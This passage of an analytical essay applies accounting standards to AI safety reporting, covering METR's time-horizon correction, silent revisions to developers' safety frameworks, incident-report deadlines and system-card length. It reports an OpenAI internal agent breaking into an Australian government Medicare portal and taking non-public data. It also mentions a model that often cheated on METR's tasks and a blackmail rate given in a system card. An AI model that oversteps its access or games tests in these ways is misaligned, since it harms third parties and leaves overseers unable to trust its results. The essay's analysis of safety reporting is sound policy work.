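Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software had also penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat.

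A small change in slope can have a large effect on *h*. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 per cent of two-hour tasks. The formula then gives *h* = 2 × 4^(1/*β*) hours. The time horizon is 8 hours if *β* is 1 and about 9.3 hours if *β* is 0.9. Making the curve 10 per cent flatter therefore raises the horizon by about 17 per cent, although the result on two-hour tasks is the same.

The correction on 3 March cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. It tended to raise weak models' horizons and changed those of models in between less. The mistake had therefore exaggerated progress from early models to recent ones.

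Under IAS 8 this would be an error, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also calls it "a modelling error correction". An earlier change was closer to a new policy. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people at least eight hours.

METR handled both the change of task set and the correction of its mistake in nearly the way IAS 8 requires. Its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists results from the old and new task sets separately, and METR recalculated the horizons of all its models after finding the mistake. But the tracker's entry for 3 March is a single line that gives no amounts, and METR's explanation of the effect is dated 20 March. IAS 8 would have required METR to disclose the amounts along with the corrected figures.

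The amounts matter to anyone who has copied the earlier figures into another document. Suppose a safety report from February gave a model's horizon as 5 hours, and a report from April gives its successor's as 6. The horizon seems to have grown by 20 per cent. If the correction lowers the first figure to 4 hours, the increase is 50 per cent.

METR's investigation also shows that a consistent method can affect models differently. The strongest models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. The same alteration did not substantially lower any other model's horizon, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of what the tasks could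 measure. Excluding the tasks METR had made public also cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent.

Most of the reasonable alternative methods that METR tried gave results within its confidence intervals, which are very wide. One alternative, which gave all models the same slope, predicted results on unseen tasks better than the current method. METR may therefore have a good reason to change its method again, in which case it would need to recalculate the older models' horizons too.

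### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

Developers also change the promises in their safety frameworks over time. A safety framework resembles a company's own accounting policies, so IAS 8's rules for a change of policy are a natural model. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how far a reader can tell what changed from developers' own accounts of their revisions.

Zhu collected the publicly released versions of the safety frameworks of twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, except for three versions that could not be retrieved. The collection has 43 framework files, including some that a developer replaced without changing the version number, and 9 related documents. Zhu also gathered the changelogs, announcements and marked-up texts (redlines) that developers published with their revisions. The main analysis follows 710 commitments through twelve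 revisions, each a pair of consecutive versions. Developers had published an account of the changes for eight of these revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account of them.

A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Zhu classed each one as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or newly added. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. This use of "material" is narrower than accounting's, because it depends on the commitment's wording rather than on readers' decisions.

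Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that the commitment had changed in that direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account mentioned the commitment, or a specific group of commitments including it, but not what had happened to it, the change was partially announced. If the account did not identify it at all, the change was silent. The silent revision rate has two versions:

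- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The eight revisions with an account contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate, which includes both groups, is 252/392, or 64 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 59 to 69). The lenient rate, which includes only the silent changes, is 118/392, or 30 per cent (26 to 35).

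| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
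| Microsoft first version to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The rates depend on how finely one divides the text. An account that describes a group of changes in one line omits more of them when each commitment is counted separately. When Zhu counted by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

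Itemised changelogs had a lower strict rate than narrative accounts (61 against 70 per cent), but with only eight revisions the difference could easily be due to chance. Redlines necessarily show every change. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Its account of that revision did not mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

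Perhaps most worryingly, 75 per cent of material changes across all twelve revisions (230 of 306, excluding new commitments) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of them were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54). Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but the share of weakenings is still 70 per cent without these mixed cases.

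Changes within one revision are not independent, so the pooled test of this difference (*p* = 0.022) probably overstates the evidence. Weakenings went unmentioned in changelogs more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, though in some the difference was very small. If direction made no difference and each revision were a coin toss, this would happen in seven or more revisions about 3.5 per cent of the time (9 in 256). Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe the new measures they worked on.

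The main weakness is the coding. Zhu used a Claude model for the first pass and then reviewed many of the codes, but no other person coded the changes independently. Reruns and checks by other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about which changes developers had announced. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the two second coders scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. On the sample they coded, their strict rates were 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58.

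All the coders used Zhu's codebook, so they may share a bias that their agreement would not reveal, as with the five weak testers in the hacking example. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also one of the companies in the study. Zhu has published the texts and the codes, so other people can repeat the work. Nobody has yet measured the same rate for other kinds of regulated document, so it is unclear whether 64 per cent is unusually high.

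Even the lenient rate is a serious problem for readers. California requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU's code must supply a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a developer can meet either duty with a general description, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. IAS 8 is closer to that proposal than California's law, because it requires a company to state the effects of a new accounting policy as well as the reasons for it.

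A developer could go further and do something like a restatement, reporting which of its existing models would have received a different danger level under the new text. This would require definite thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number, although the announcement described the levels as "sharpened". Readers could have compared the old threshold, at least roughly, with an estimate such as METR's that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

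### Whether standardising early would preserve poor tests

Requiring every developer to use the same tests would make results easier to compare. The objection is that the tests are still poor, and a rule written now would force developers to keep using them. METR's tasks support this objection. If a regulator had adopted the original set in 2025, the official measure would have had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more and a mistake in the curve fitting. METR considers even the expanded set nearly saturated. Similarly, a rule that adopted ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness would have prevented developers from reporting the Provider Adapter results instead.

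A poor standard test could also do more harm than having none. Developers would have a reason to train for it, and a low score would carry official approval. Accounting boards accept some loss of comparability to avoid keeping an inferior method. FASB says that a temporary reduction in comparability may be worthwhile if a new standard improves relevance or faithful representation in the long term, and that disclosure can partly make up for the reduction.

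However, waiting for good tests also has drawbacks. A developer with no set method can choose the harness, tasks and scoring rule that make its model look safest, and choose different ones for the next model. Shared methods also make mistakes easier to correct. METR could fix its error for every model at once because it had used the same software for all of them. If each developer had estimated its own horizons, someone would have had to find and correct the errors one company at a time.

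The objection is strong against requiring fixed tests, but it hardly applies to rules about how developers describe their tests. A board could already require developers to name the harness, state which safeguards were active, give every version of a document its own number, and disclose the size of any change in method. These rules would not become harmful if a better test appeared.

Common tests could come next where a reasonable one exists, provided that developers may also report better ones and that the board reviews the common test on a fixed date. When the board replaces a test, developers should run both the old and new tests on the same model at least once. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent on the old test and 50 on the new one, and its successor scores 60 on the new one. Without the first model's score on the new test, the record would show a fall from 70 to 60, even though the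 successor did 10 points better on the new test.

Accounting boards have also narrowed choices gradually. The earlier version of IAS 8 let companies choose whether to restate past figures, and the IASB removed the choice in 2003. Until then, readers had to compare companies that had chosen differently, but they could see from the accounts which treatment each had used.

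## Timeliness and understandability

A hospital choosing between two developers' models needs both safety reports before it signs a contract. FASB defines timeliness as having information available to decision makers in time to be capable of influencing their decisions. Information usually becomes less useful as it ages, although old results can still help people who study trends. Understandability, the last enhancing characteristic, is whether readers can make sense of the information.

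### Why timeliness has the lower rank

FASB's 1980 text made timeliness part of relevance. The international framework of 1989 treated it as a constraint, since delayed information could lose its relevance. In 2006 the two boards proposed to keep timeliness within relevance, but some respondents pointed out that it is not part of relevance in the same sense as predictive and confirmatory value. The boards agreed and made it a separate, enhancing characteristic.

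FASB ranks timeliness below relevance and faithful representation because information with those two qualities may still be useful when it is late, especially for confirming or correcting earlier judgements. Suppose an investor expects a company to earn $10 million, and the accounts arrive two months late and show $7 million. She has lost the chance to act early, but she can still sell her shares and improve her forecast for next year.

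### Releases that nobody can reverse

An investor can still use late accounts because she faces the same decision repeatedly. But a developer cannot reverse its decision to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. A safety report that comes out a month after the release cannot affect that decision, however relevant and faithful it is.

A late report can still affect other decisions. A government can prepare defences, a business can stop using the model, and researchers can compare the developer's earlier claims with its results before the next release. FASB's reason therefore holds for these readers, but the delay may harm them far more than it would harm an investor.

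For example, suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need 30 days to fix the flaw once they know about it. If the developer publishes its report along with the weights, attackers have 30 days to use the model against unprotected hospitals. If it publishes the same report 21 days after the weights, attackers have 51 days. If it privately gives hospitals the same information 30 days before release, attackers have none. A report published on release day is therefore in time for someone deciding whether to buy the model, but 30 days too late for the hospitals.

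A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards after readers object, but it cannot undo harm that happened in the meantime.

It would be better to keep timeliness as an enhancing characteristic of safety reports, although one could argue that it should be fundamental. Information is relevant if it can make a difference to a decision, so information that arrives after an irreversible decision is not relevant to that decision. The 1989 description of timeliness as a constraint on relevance fits this case better than the current one. But information that lacks a fundamental characteristic is useless by definition, so if timeliness were fundamental, a developer that had missed its deadline could argue that there was no point in publishing at all. Each deadline should depend on what the reader has to decide and how long they need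 to act.

### Legal deadlines

The main deadlines come from *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the safety chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the EU's code.

| | Report on a new model | Report on a changed model | First report of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment of a substantially modified version | 15 days after discovery |
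| **RAISE Act** | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts enough to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
| **EU code** | By the time the model is on the market | Before a deliberate change reaches the market | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

Both American laws shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

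None of these rules guarantees readers time with the report before the model is released. A developer complies with the American laws if it publishes its report when it releases the model. Under the EU code, the developer sends the full report to the AI Office, the regulator, which may accept it up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code sets no date for publishing it.

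The EU code does more than the American laws to keep a report up to date. Under the code, a developer must revise its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Those grounds can include a serious incident, a near miss, new tools that increase what the model can do, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the developer doesn't have to update the report if researchers find a much better way to elicit dangerous behaviour from an unchanged model.

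The penalties for lateness are modest. New York can fine a large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine is therefore at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

### The record on release reports

The best-known late report is the model card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave the public access to the model on 25 March 2025, in a release it described as experimental, and published the card 22 days later, on 16 April. SB 53 did not exist then. The experimental label would probably not excuse the delay now, because the act treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer could try to claim that exception for a public preview, but it would have difficulty showing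 that it gave millions of ordinary users access mainly for those purposes.

Developers now normally publish a safety report when they release a major model, but no one appears to have published a count of the delays for models released in 2026. A count would also need to include later corrections. OpenAI added its warning about absent failures to the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, so customers who decided in those six days did not have the warning.

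### Periodic reports and event reports

Companies listed in the United States publish accounts every quarter and every year. They must also report certain important events, such as bankruptcy, usually within four business days, so that investors do not have to wait for the next quarterly report to learn of them. Safety reporting needs the same division between regular reports and reports of particular events. A report written for a release cannot cover an incident that happens two months later, and the next release may be months away.

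OpenAI's handling of an incident in Australia shows how long an event report can take. In June 2026, one of its internal agents, which did not have the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public data. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the main dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* supplies the date on which the agency reported the breach:

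| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent runs | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 85 |
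| 15 September | Services Australia reports the breach to the national cybersecurity centre | 89 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has been told | 93 |

For the first 55 of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach, and for at least the remaining 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second period. But the agency needed the information from the first day to close the hole in its server. Its staff were still confirming the flaw on 14 September, so other attackers could presumably have used it throughout. To shorten the first period, a developer has to monitor its agents more closely.

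According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had planned to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, and now accepts that it should have shared its early results. The agency needed a prompt report more than a complete one. OpenAI's email explained that a model had, without a password, made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. That was enough for the agency to start work, and OpenAI did not need to understand why its agent had behaved that way before sending it.

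The incident laws might not have required a report of the breach. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach seems to fit none of these, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline, but it is doubtful that this applies to a breach in Australia. If the deadlines had applied and started on 12 August, a report would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU code and 27 August in California.

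Even then, OpenAI would have met its duty by telling a regulator in New York, Brussels or California. Those officials could not repair an Australian server, and the American laws allow but do not require them to pass a report on. Timeliness requires the information to reach the person who has to make the decision. For an incident like this one, a developer should have to notify both its regulator and the victim.

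### Early reports and unreliable reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns against setting deadlines too tightly. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that if a deadline assumes the developer has already found the root cause, the developer will either send a premature and unreliable report or face an unrealistic burden.

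This is a good reason to report in stages, as the EU code already requires. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victim, the chain of events and the model involved, as far as the developer knows them. The root-cause analysis can come later. The developer sends further information at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The American laws require even less at first: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short, plain description. Developers may amend their reports later. The objection therefore has little force against any of these laws, though it would matter if a regulator demanded a full explanation within 72 hours.

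The Forum also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and less severe incidents, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. That danger is real, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. But the Medicare breach probably fell below the American thresholds, so OpenAI's disclosure was in effect voluntary, and it took at least 29 days. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Australian breach was not among them. OpenAI puts incidents affecting third parties on what it calls its "Slow Track", although it intends to publish an initial notice of each as soon as possible. Giving a victim time to repair a flaw can be a good reason to delay publication, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

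### What understandability requires

Understandability means clear and concise presentation, but it also depends on the reader. FASB assumes that readers have a reasonable knowledge of business and economic activities and study the report diligently. Readers are now responsible for studying the report, whereas earlier frameworks required only that they be willing to. Even well-informed readers may sometimes need an adviser.

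Some information is too complex to make simple. Leaving it out might make a report easier to read, but the report would be incomplete and could mislead. FASB also describes people who opposed a new accounting method that would have produced useful information because some users might not understand it. In its view, they were treating understandability as more important than relevance. Because understandability ranks lower, a preparer may not omit information for being difficult, but should explain it as clearly as possible.

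METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good test of this rule. The simplest report would give only the figure from METR's usual scoring method, 11.3 hours, which would mislead readers. A report could say: "We could not measure this reliably, because the model often cheated. Depending on how we count cheating, the estimate ranges from about 11 hours to more than 270." This is longer, but a journalist could understand it without knowing how METR fits its curves. The confidence intervals and scoring rules could follow for researchers.

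A writer also has to put an explanation where readers will see it. TNW's launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the earlier model's score, which came from a different harness. Journalists are informed readers, but they have to write quickly on launch day. Naming the harness next to each score would have helped them more than an explanation in another document. Giving them the report a few days early, under embargo, would also have helped, so poor timeliness can make a report harder to understand.

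### The length of a system card

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. It takes about six hours to read at three minutes a page. A researcher who specialises in these models can read all of it, but a hospital manager comparing four models, each with a card of that length, would need about 24 hours, or three working days.

The card's introduction helps by explaining the release decision, so a reader learns early that Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4. But the tests behind that decision are in the last chapter, after long chapters on the model's behaviour and possible welfare. A reader looking for the biological weapons tests must know where to look or read most of the document first.

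SB 53 does little to make reports easier to understand. It requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, and a developer may publish them in a larger document such as a system card. The law requires clear and conspicuous publication but sets no order or maximum length, so a developer could spread the summaries over a hundred pages.

There appears to be no published study of how people use system cards, including which parts they read and whether they draw the right conclusions. FASB's assumption of a diligent reader is therefore untested for system cards. A developer could test it cheaply by giving a card to 20 journalists and 20 business customers and asking them a few questions, such as whether the 84 per cent blackmail rate is an estimate for ordinary use. If half of them said yes, the developer would know that the card needed rewriting, even if every sentence in it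 was correct.

### How accounting boards have dealt with long reports

Investors have complained for years that the notes to company accounts are too long and contain too much boilerplate. The boards have responded mainly by removing immaterial information rather than limiting length. In 2014 the IASB amended IAS 1, its presentation standard, to clarify that companies need not disclose immaterial information, even if a standard lists it, and must not bury material information among immaterial details. In 2021 it told companies to describe their material accounting policies instead of all their "significant" ones, because many had been copying out the standards' requirements.

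In 2018 FASB removed several required disclosures about fair value, including a description of how a company values the assets that are hardest to price, but it also added others.

In a more ambitious attempt, the IASB proposed in 2021 to replace lists of required items in two standards with broader statements of what investors need to know. Each company would decide how to meet that need. Many respondents feared that the resulting disclosures would be harder to compare, audit and enforce, and the board dropped the changes to both standards.

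Developers of AI models could shorten their reports by the same test of materiality, but usually no auditor would challenge their judgement. It would be safer to keep the full results and put a summary of perhaps five pages in front of them. The summary could follow the same order for every model and give, for each danger, the conclusion, the strongest evidence against that conclusion and the page where the tests begin. At the same three minutes a page, the hospital manager could read four summaries in an hour, and researchers would still have the full results.

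## How accounting boards have used the characteristics to settle disputes

Accounting boards often have to choose between two treatments that each have some of the qualities of useful information. FASB accepts that the objective of financial reporting leaves much to judgement, and presents the characteristics as the first step in making that judgement. Four disputes, about unsold goods, oil reserves, market values and bad loans, give some idea of how much the characteristics help.

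### The procedure for choosing

Under FASB's procedure, a board starts with the most relevant type of information and moves to the next most relevant until it finds one that is available and that the company can represent faithfully. Suppose a company discovers an oil field. Investors would probably most like to know what the oil is worth, but the company must estimate the quantity, future prices and the cost of extraction to work that out. If the board decides that nobody can represent the value faithfully, it moves on to the quantity of oil, and then perhaps to what the company spent on finding it. The amount spent is easy to establish from invoices, but investors can learn little about the field from it.

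A board can use the enhancing characteristics to choose between two treatments that are equally relevant and faithful. FASB wants as much of each enhancing characteristic as possible but does not rank them, and accepts that a board may have to give up some of one to get more of another. For instance, waiting for an audit makes a figure more verifiable but less timely.

The procedure leaves open the hardest question, which is how faithful a figure must be to pass the check. It also favours relevance, because it stops at the first type of information that passes. If the value of the oil barely passes and the quantity passes easily, a board following the steps literally would report only the value, even if the quantity is almost as relevant. Some commenters on FASB's draft thought that the most important characteristic varies with the circumstances and that the board should not rank the characteristics.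 FASB kept the ranking but notes that its own members gave different weights to different factors.

The procedure dates from 2010, so the boards could not have followed it when they made the main decisions on inventories and oil or issued the first standard on fair value levels. But they were already arguing about relevance and reliability in those cases.

### Last-in, first-out inventories

A shop that buys identical lamps at different prices needs a rule for which prices to deduct from its sales. Under first-in, first-out (FIFO), it deducts the oldest prices first. Under last-in, first-out (LIFO), it deducts the newest first and leaves the oldest in its inventory, regardless of which lamps it sold.

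Suppose a shop has kept 100 lamps in stock for many years. The first 100 it bought cost $10 each, and those it bought last year cost $28 each. This year the shop buys 100 at $30 each and sells 100 at $40 each. Next year it buys none and sells the remaining 100, again at $40 each.

| | FIFO | LIFO |
|---|---|---|
| This year's sales | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of lamps sold | $2,800 | $3,000 |
| **This year's profit** | **$1,200** | **$1,000** |
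| Inventory at the end of this year | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Next year's sales | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of lamps sold | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| **Next year's profit** | **$1,000** | **$3,000** |

LIFO gives a sensible profit this year, because the shop had to pay $30 for each replacement lamp and so gained $10 on each sale. But it values the inventory at a third of what the lamps cost to replace, and next year the shop's profit triples on the same sales. Most of that profit comes from price rises over many earlier years.

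The IASB removed the LIFO option from IAS 2, its inventory standard, in 2003. The IFRS Foundation's *Basis for Conclusions on IAS 2 Inventories* (2022) gives the reasons. LIFO treats the newest goods as sold first, though they generally aren't. It also leaves old prices in the balance sheet and can distort profit when a company runs down its stock, as in the shop's second year.

Supporters of LIFO argued mainly that it makes the profit figure more relevant by partly adjusting it for rising prices. The IASB replied that companies should not measure profit in a way that is inconsistent with how they measure inventory. It added that LIFO does not adjust for prices systematically, because the result depends on how close the cost of the latest purchases is to replacement cost at the end of the period.

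Oil and gas companies argued that the large stocks they hold for security, often at least 90 days of sales, are closer to long-term assets than to goods awaiting sale. The IASB answered that such stocks do not match the layers of old purchases in a last-in, first-out (LIFO) calculation. Other respondents mentioned heaps of coal or scrap metal, where companies add and remove material at the top, so the newest material leaves first. The IASB still allows companies in such cases to use specific costs that follow the actual flow.

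The most practical objection was about tax. In some countries, a company can use LIFO for tax only if it also uses LIFO in its accounts, and LIFO lowers taxable profit when prices rise. The IASB held that tax advantages in particular countries do not justify an inferior accounting treatment and that the problem may be for local tax authorities to address. A board for safety reports would hear similar arguments. Developers might ask to keep a weak test because some government's purchasing rules refer to it.

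The framework came closer to settling this dispute than it did the other three. The IASB said it removed LIFO because the method does not faithfully represent the flow of goods, and it used the purpose of financial reports to dismiss the tax argument. But the framework was not enough by itself, since the IASB's predecessor had adopted it in 1989 and still kept LIFO as an allowed alternative when it revised IAS 2 in 1993. By 2003 the IASB was also trying to reduce the number of options in its standards, which gave it another reason to remove LIFO.

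The stated reason also doesn't explain why the IASB kept the weighted average method, since a shop that sells its oldest lamps first does not sell them at an average cost. But the average method avoids LIFO's worst result. In the example, it would value this year's closing inventory at $2,900, close to the $3,000 replacement cost.

American rules still permit LIFO, and American tax law requires companies that use it for tax to use it in their main reports to shareholders too. An American retailer's inventory may therefore not be comparable with a European competitor's unless readers adjust one of the figures. FASB's framework also requires faithful representation, but that requirement has not led FASB to remove LIFO.

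### Oil and gas reserves, 1978 to 1982

American oil companies had two ways of accounting for unsuccessful drilling. Suppose a company drills ten wells at $10 million each and finds oil in two. Under the successful efforts method, it deducts the $80 million spent on dry holes from profit immediately and records the other $20 million as an asset. Under full costing, it records all $100 million as an asset and spreads the cost over later years. The company doesn't record the value of the oil under either method, so the initial figures would be the same whether the oil was worth $200 million or $2 billion.

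According to the SEC Historical Society's *Oil and Gas*, roughly half of companies used each method. In 1975 Congress, which wanted a reliable energy database, directed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ensure that the oil and gas industry had suitable accounting practices. The SEC could rely on FASB to write the rules, and in December 1977 FASB issued SFAS 19, which allowed only successful efforts.

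The strongest argument for a single method was comparability. *Oil and Gas Accounting Standards*, from the government's General Accounting Office, called for a uniform standard for that reason, though it accepted that the SEC should consider effects on energy supply and competition. Small producers, who mostly used full costing, objected because they feared that successful efforts would make their profits lower and more erratic, which would put off lenders and discourage exploration. In *Financial Accounting and Reporting by Oil and Gas Producing Companies*, FASB (1978) disagreed, citing evidence that independent producers already using successful efforts competed well and could finance their drilling.

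The small producers won support in Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission, and in August 1978 the SEC overruled FASB and allowed both methods. It also said that neither was good enough. According to *Oil & Gas accounting* by Schreider (1980), a partner at the accounting firm Touche Ross, the SEC reasoned that traditional methods did not give investors enough information about a producer's position and results, and that a method that valued proved reserves would. Under the SEC's alternative, reserve recognition accounting, a company would record its proved reserves as an asset and include changes in them in its profit, while deducting the costs of finding oil.

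This was an argument from relevance, and opponents objected that the figures were uncertain. The audit committee of Standard Oil of California described the plan as "radical, untested and impractical". The SEC had itself recognised that nobody could estimate reserves precisely, so it planned to introduce the method in stages over several years and began with supplementary disclosures. By 1980, Schreider still considered uncertainty about the reserves the main problem for companies and auditors, and the SEC had postponed its requirement to audit some of the information. In 1981 the SEC gave up on putting reserve values in the main accounts because it had concluded they were too uncertain.

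FASB then developed a set of supplementary disclosures, which it issued as SFAS 69 in November 1982. They include a "standardized measure" of the future cash from proved reserves:

Standardized measure = Σ (*Iₜ* − *Cₜ* − *Tₜ*) / 1.10^*t*

Here *Iₜ* is the income from selling the oil produced in year *t*, *Cₜ* is the cost of developing and producing it, and *Tₜ* is income tax. Money received later is worth less today, so the formula divides by 1.10 for each year of waiting, which is a fixed discount rate of 10 per cent.

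For example, a field that produces 100,000 barrels a year for three years, at $70 a barrel, brings in $3 million a year after $3 million in annual costs and $1 million in annual tax. The standardized measure, which discounts at 10 per cent, is 3/1.10 + 3/1.21 + 3/1.331, or about $7.5 million. If companies could choose their own rates, one using 5 per cent would report $8.2 million and one using 15 per cent would report $6.8 million. The fixed rate removes that difference, but it can also make unlike fields look alike, because it applies even to a field in a war zone, where a buyer would demand a much higher return.

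FASB later changed another fixed assumption, the price of oil. Companies originally had to use the price at the end of the year, according to SEC staff guidance, and could include later price changes only if a contract provided for them. FASB's *Oil and Gas Topic 932*, an update from January 2010, replaced the year-end price with the average of the prices on the first day of each month over the previous 12 months. Suppose oil costs $100 on the first of each month from January to November, $60 on 1 December and $45 at the end of the year. The average is about $97. Averaging keeps one unusual day from distorting the measure, but it gives far too high a value after a lasting fall in price.

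The standardized measure is faithful only if readers understand that it results from a prescribed calculation and is not an estimate of what a buyer would pay. Many readers may not understand this. *Understanding SEC Oil and Gas Reserve Reporting*, by the consultancy Stout, warns that people can mistake a closely related figure, PV-10, for the market value of the reserves, although the SEC's purpose was to make companies' figures comparable.

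Political pressure, not the framework, settled the part of the dispute about which cost method companies should use, and both methods are still acceptable. FASB published its first Concepts Statement in November 1978, three months after the SEC overruled the board, and its statement on qualitative characteristics in 1980. The decision about reserve values fits the later procedure better. The SEC began with the most relevant information, found that companies could not represent it well enough for the main accounts, and settled for something less ambitious.

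The procedure omits the SEC and FASB's solution, which was to keep the costs in the main accounts and report the uncertain value beside them. Safety reports could treat estimates of expected harm the same way. For instance, every developer could calculate a supplementary figure from the same assumed number of attackers. Readers could then compare models without worrying that each developer had picked a convenient number, but they would need a clear warning that the figure was not a forecast.

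### Fair value and its three levels

Fair value is the price a company would receive for selling an asset in an orderly transaction on the reporting date. People who favour it appeal to relevance, because investors need to know if a bond the company bought for $100 now trades at $70. People who favour original cost point out that anyone can check it against a receipt, whereas many fair values come from the company's own models. The fair value of a bond that trades every day is also easy to check, so the dispute is mostly about assets without a market.

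In September 2006 FASB issued SFAS 157, *Fair Value Measurements*. Earlier American standards had defined fair value in different ways, and SFAS 157 gave one definition and one method. It did not require fair value for any new kind of asset, so it left the main argument to other standards. It did require companies to sort their fair values into three levels:

| Level | Inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
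| 1 | Quoted prices in an active market for the identical item | Shares in a large listed company |
| 2 | Other inputs that outsiders can observe | A rarely traded bond, valued from the yields on similar bonds |
| 3 | Inputs that outsiders cannot observe | A stake in a private company, valued from its managers' sales forecasts |

A figure takes the level of the lowest-level input that significantly affects the result. A company might value its stake in a private company using a published interest rate, the share prices of similar listed companies and its managers' sales forecast. If the forecast significantly affects the result, the whole figure belongs in level 3, however good the other inputs are.

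Level 1 also has a rule that puts verifiability ahead of relevance. A company that owns a million shares priced at $20 must value them at $20 million, even if the market is so thin that selling all of them at once would push the price down to $15. Any two accountants will agree on $20 million, but a reader who uses that figure to estimate how much cash the company could raise this week will overestimate it by a third.

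Companies must disclose the most about level 3 figures. Among other things, they must show how the total changed over the year, showing gains and losses separately from purchases and sales. IFRS 13, which the IASB issued in 2011, uses the same three levels. It also requires companies to disclose the effect of any reasonably possible change in an unobservable input that would significantly change the value of level 3 financial assets.

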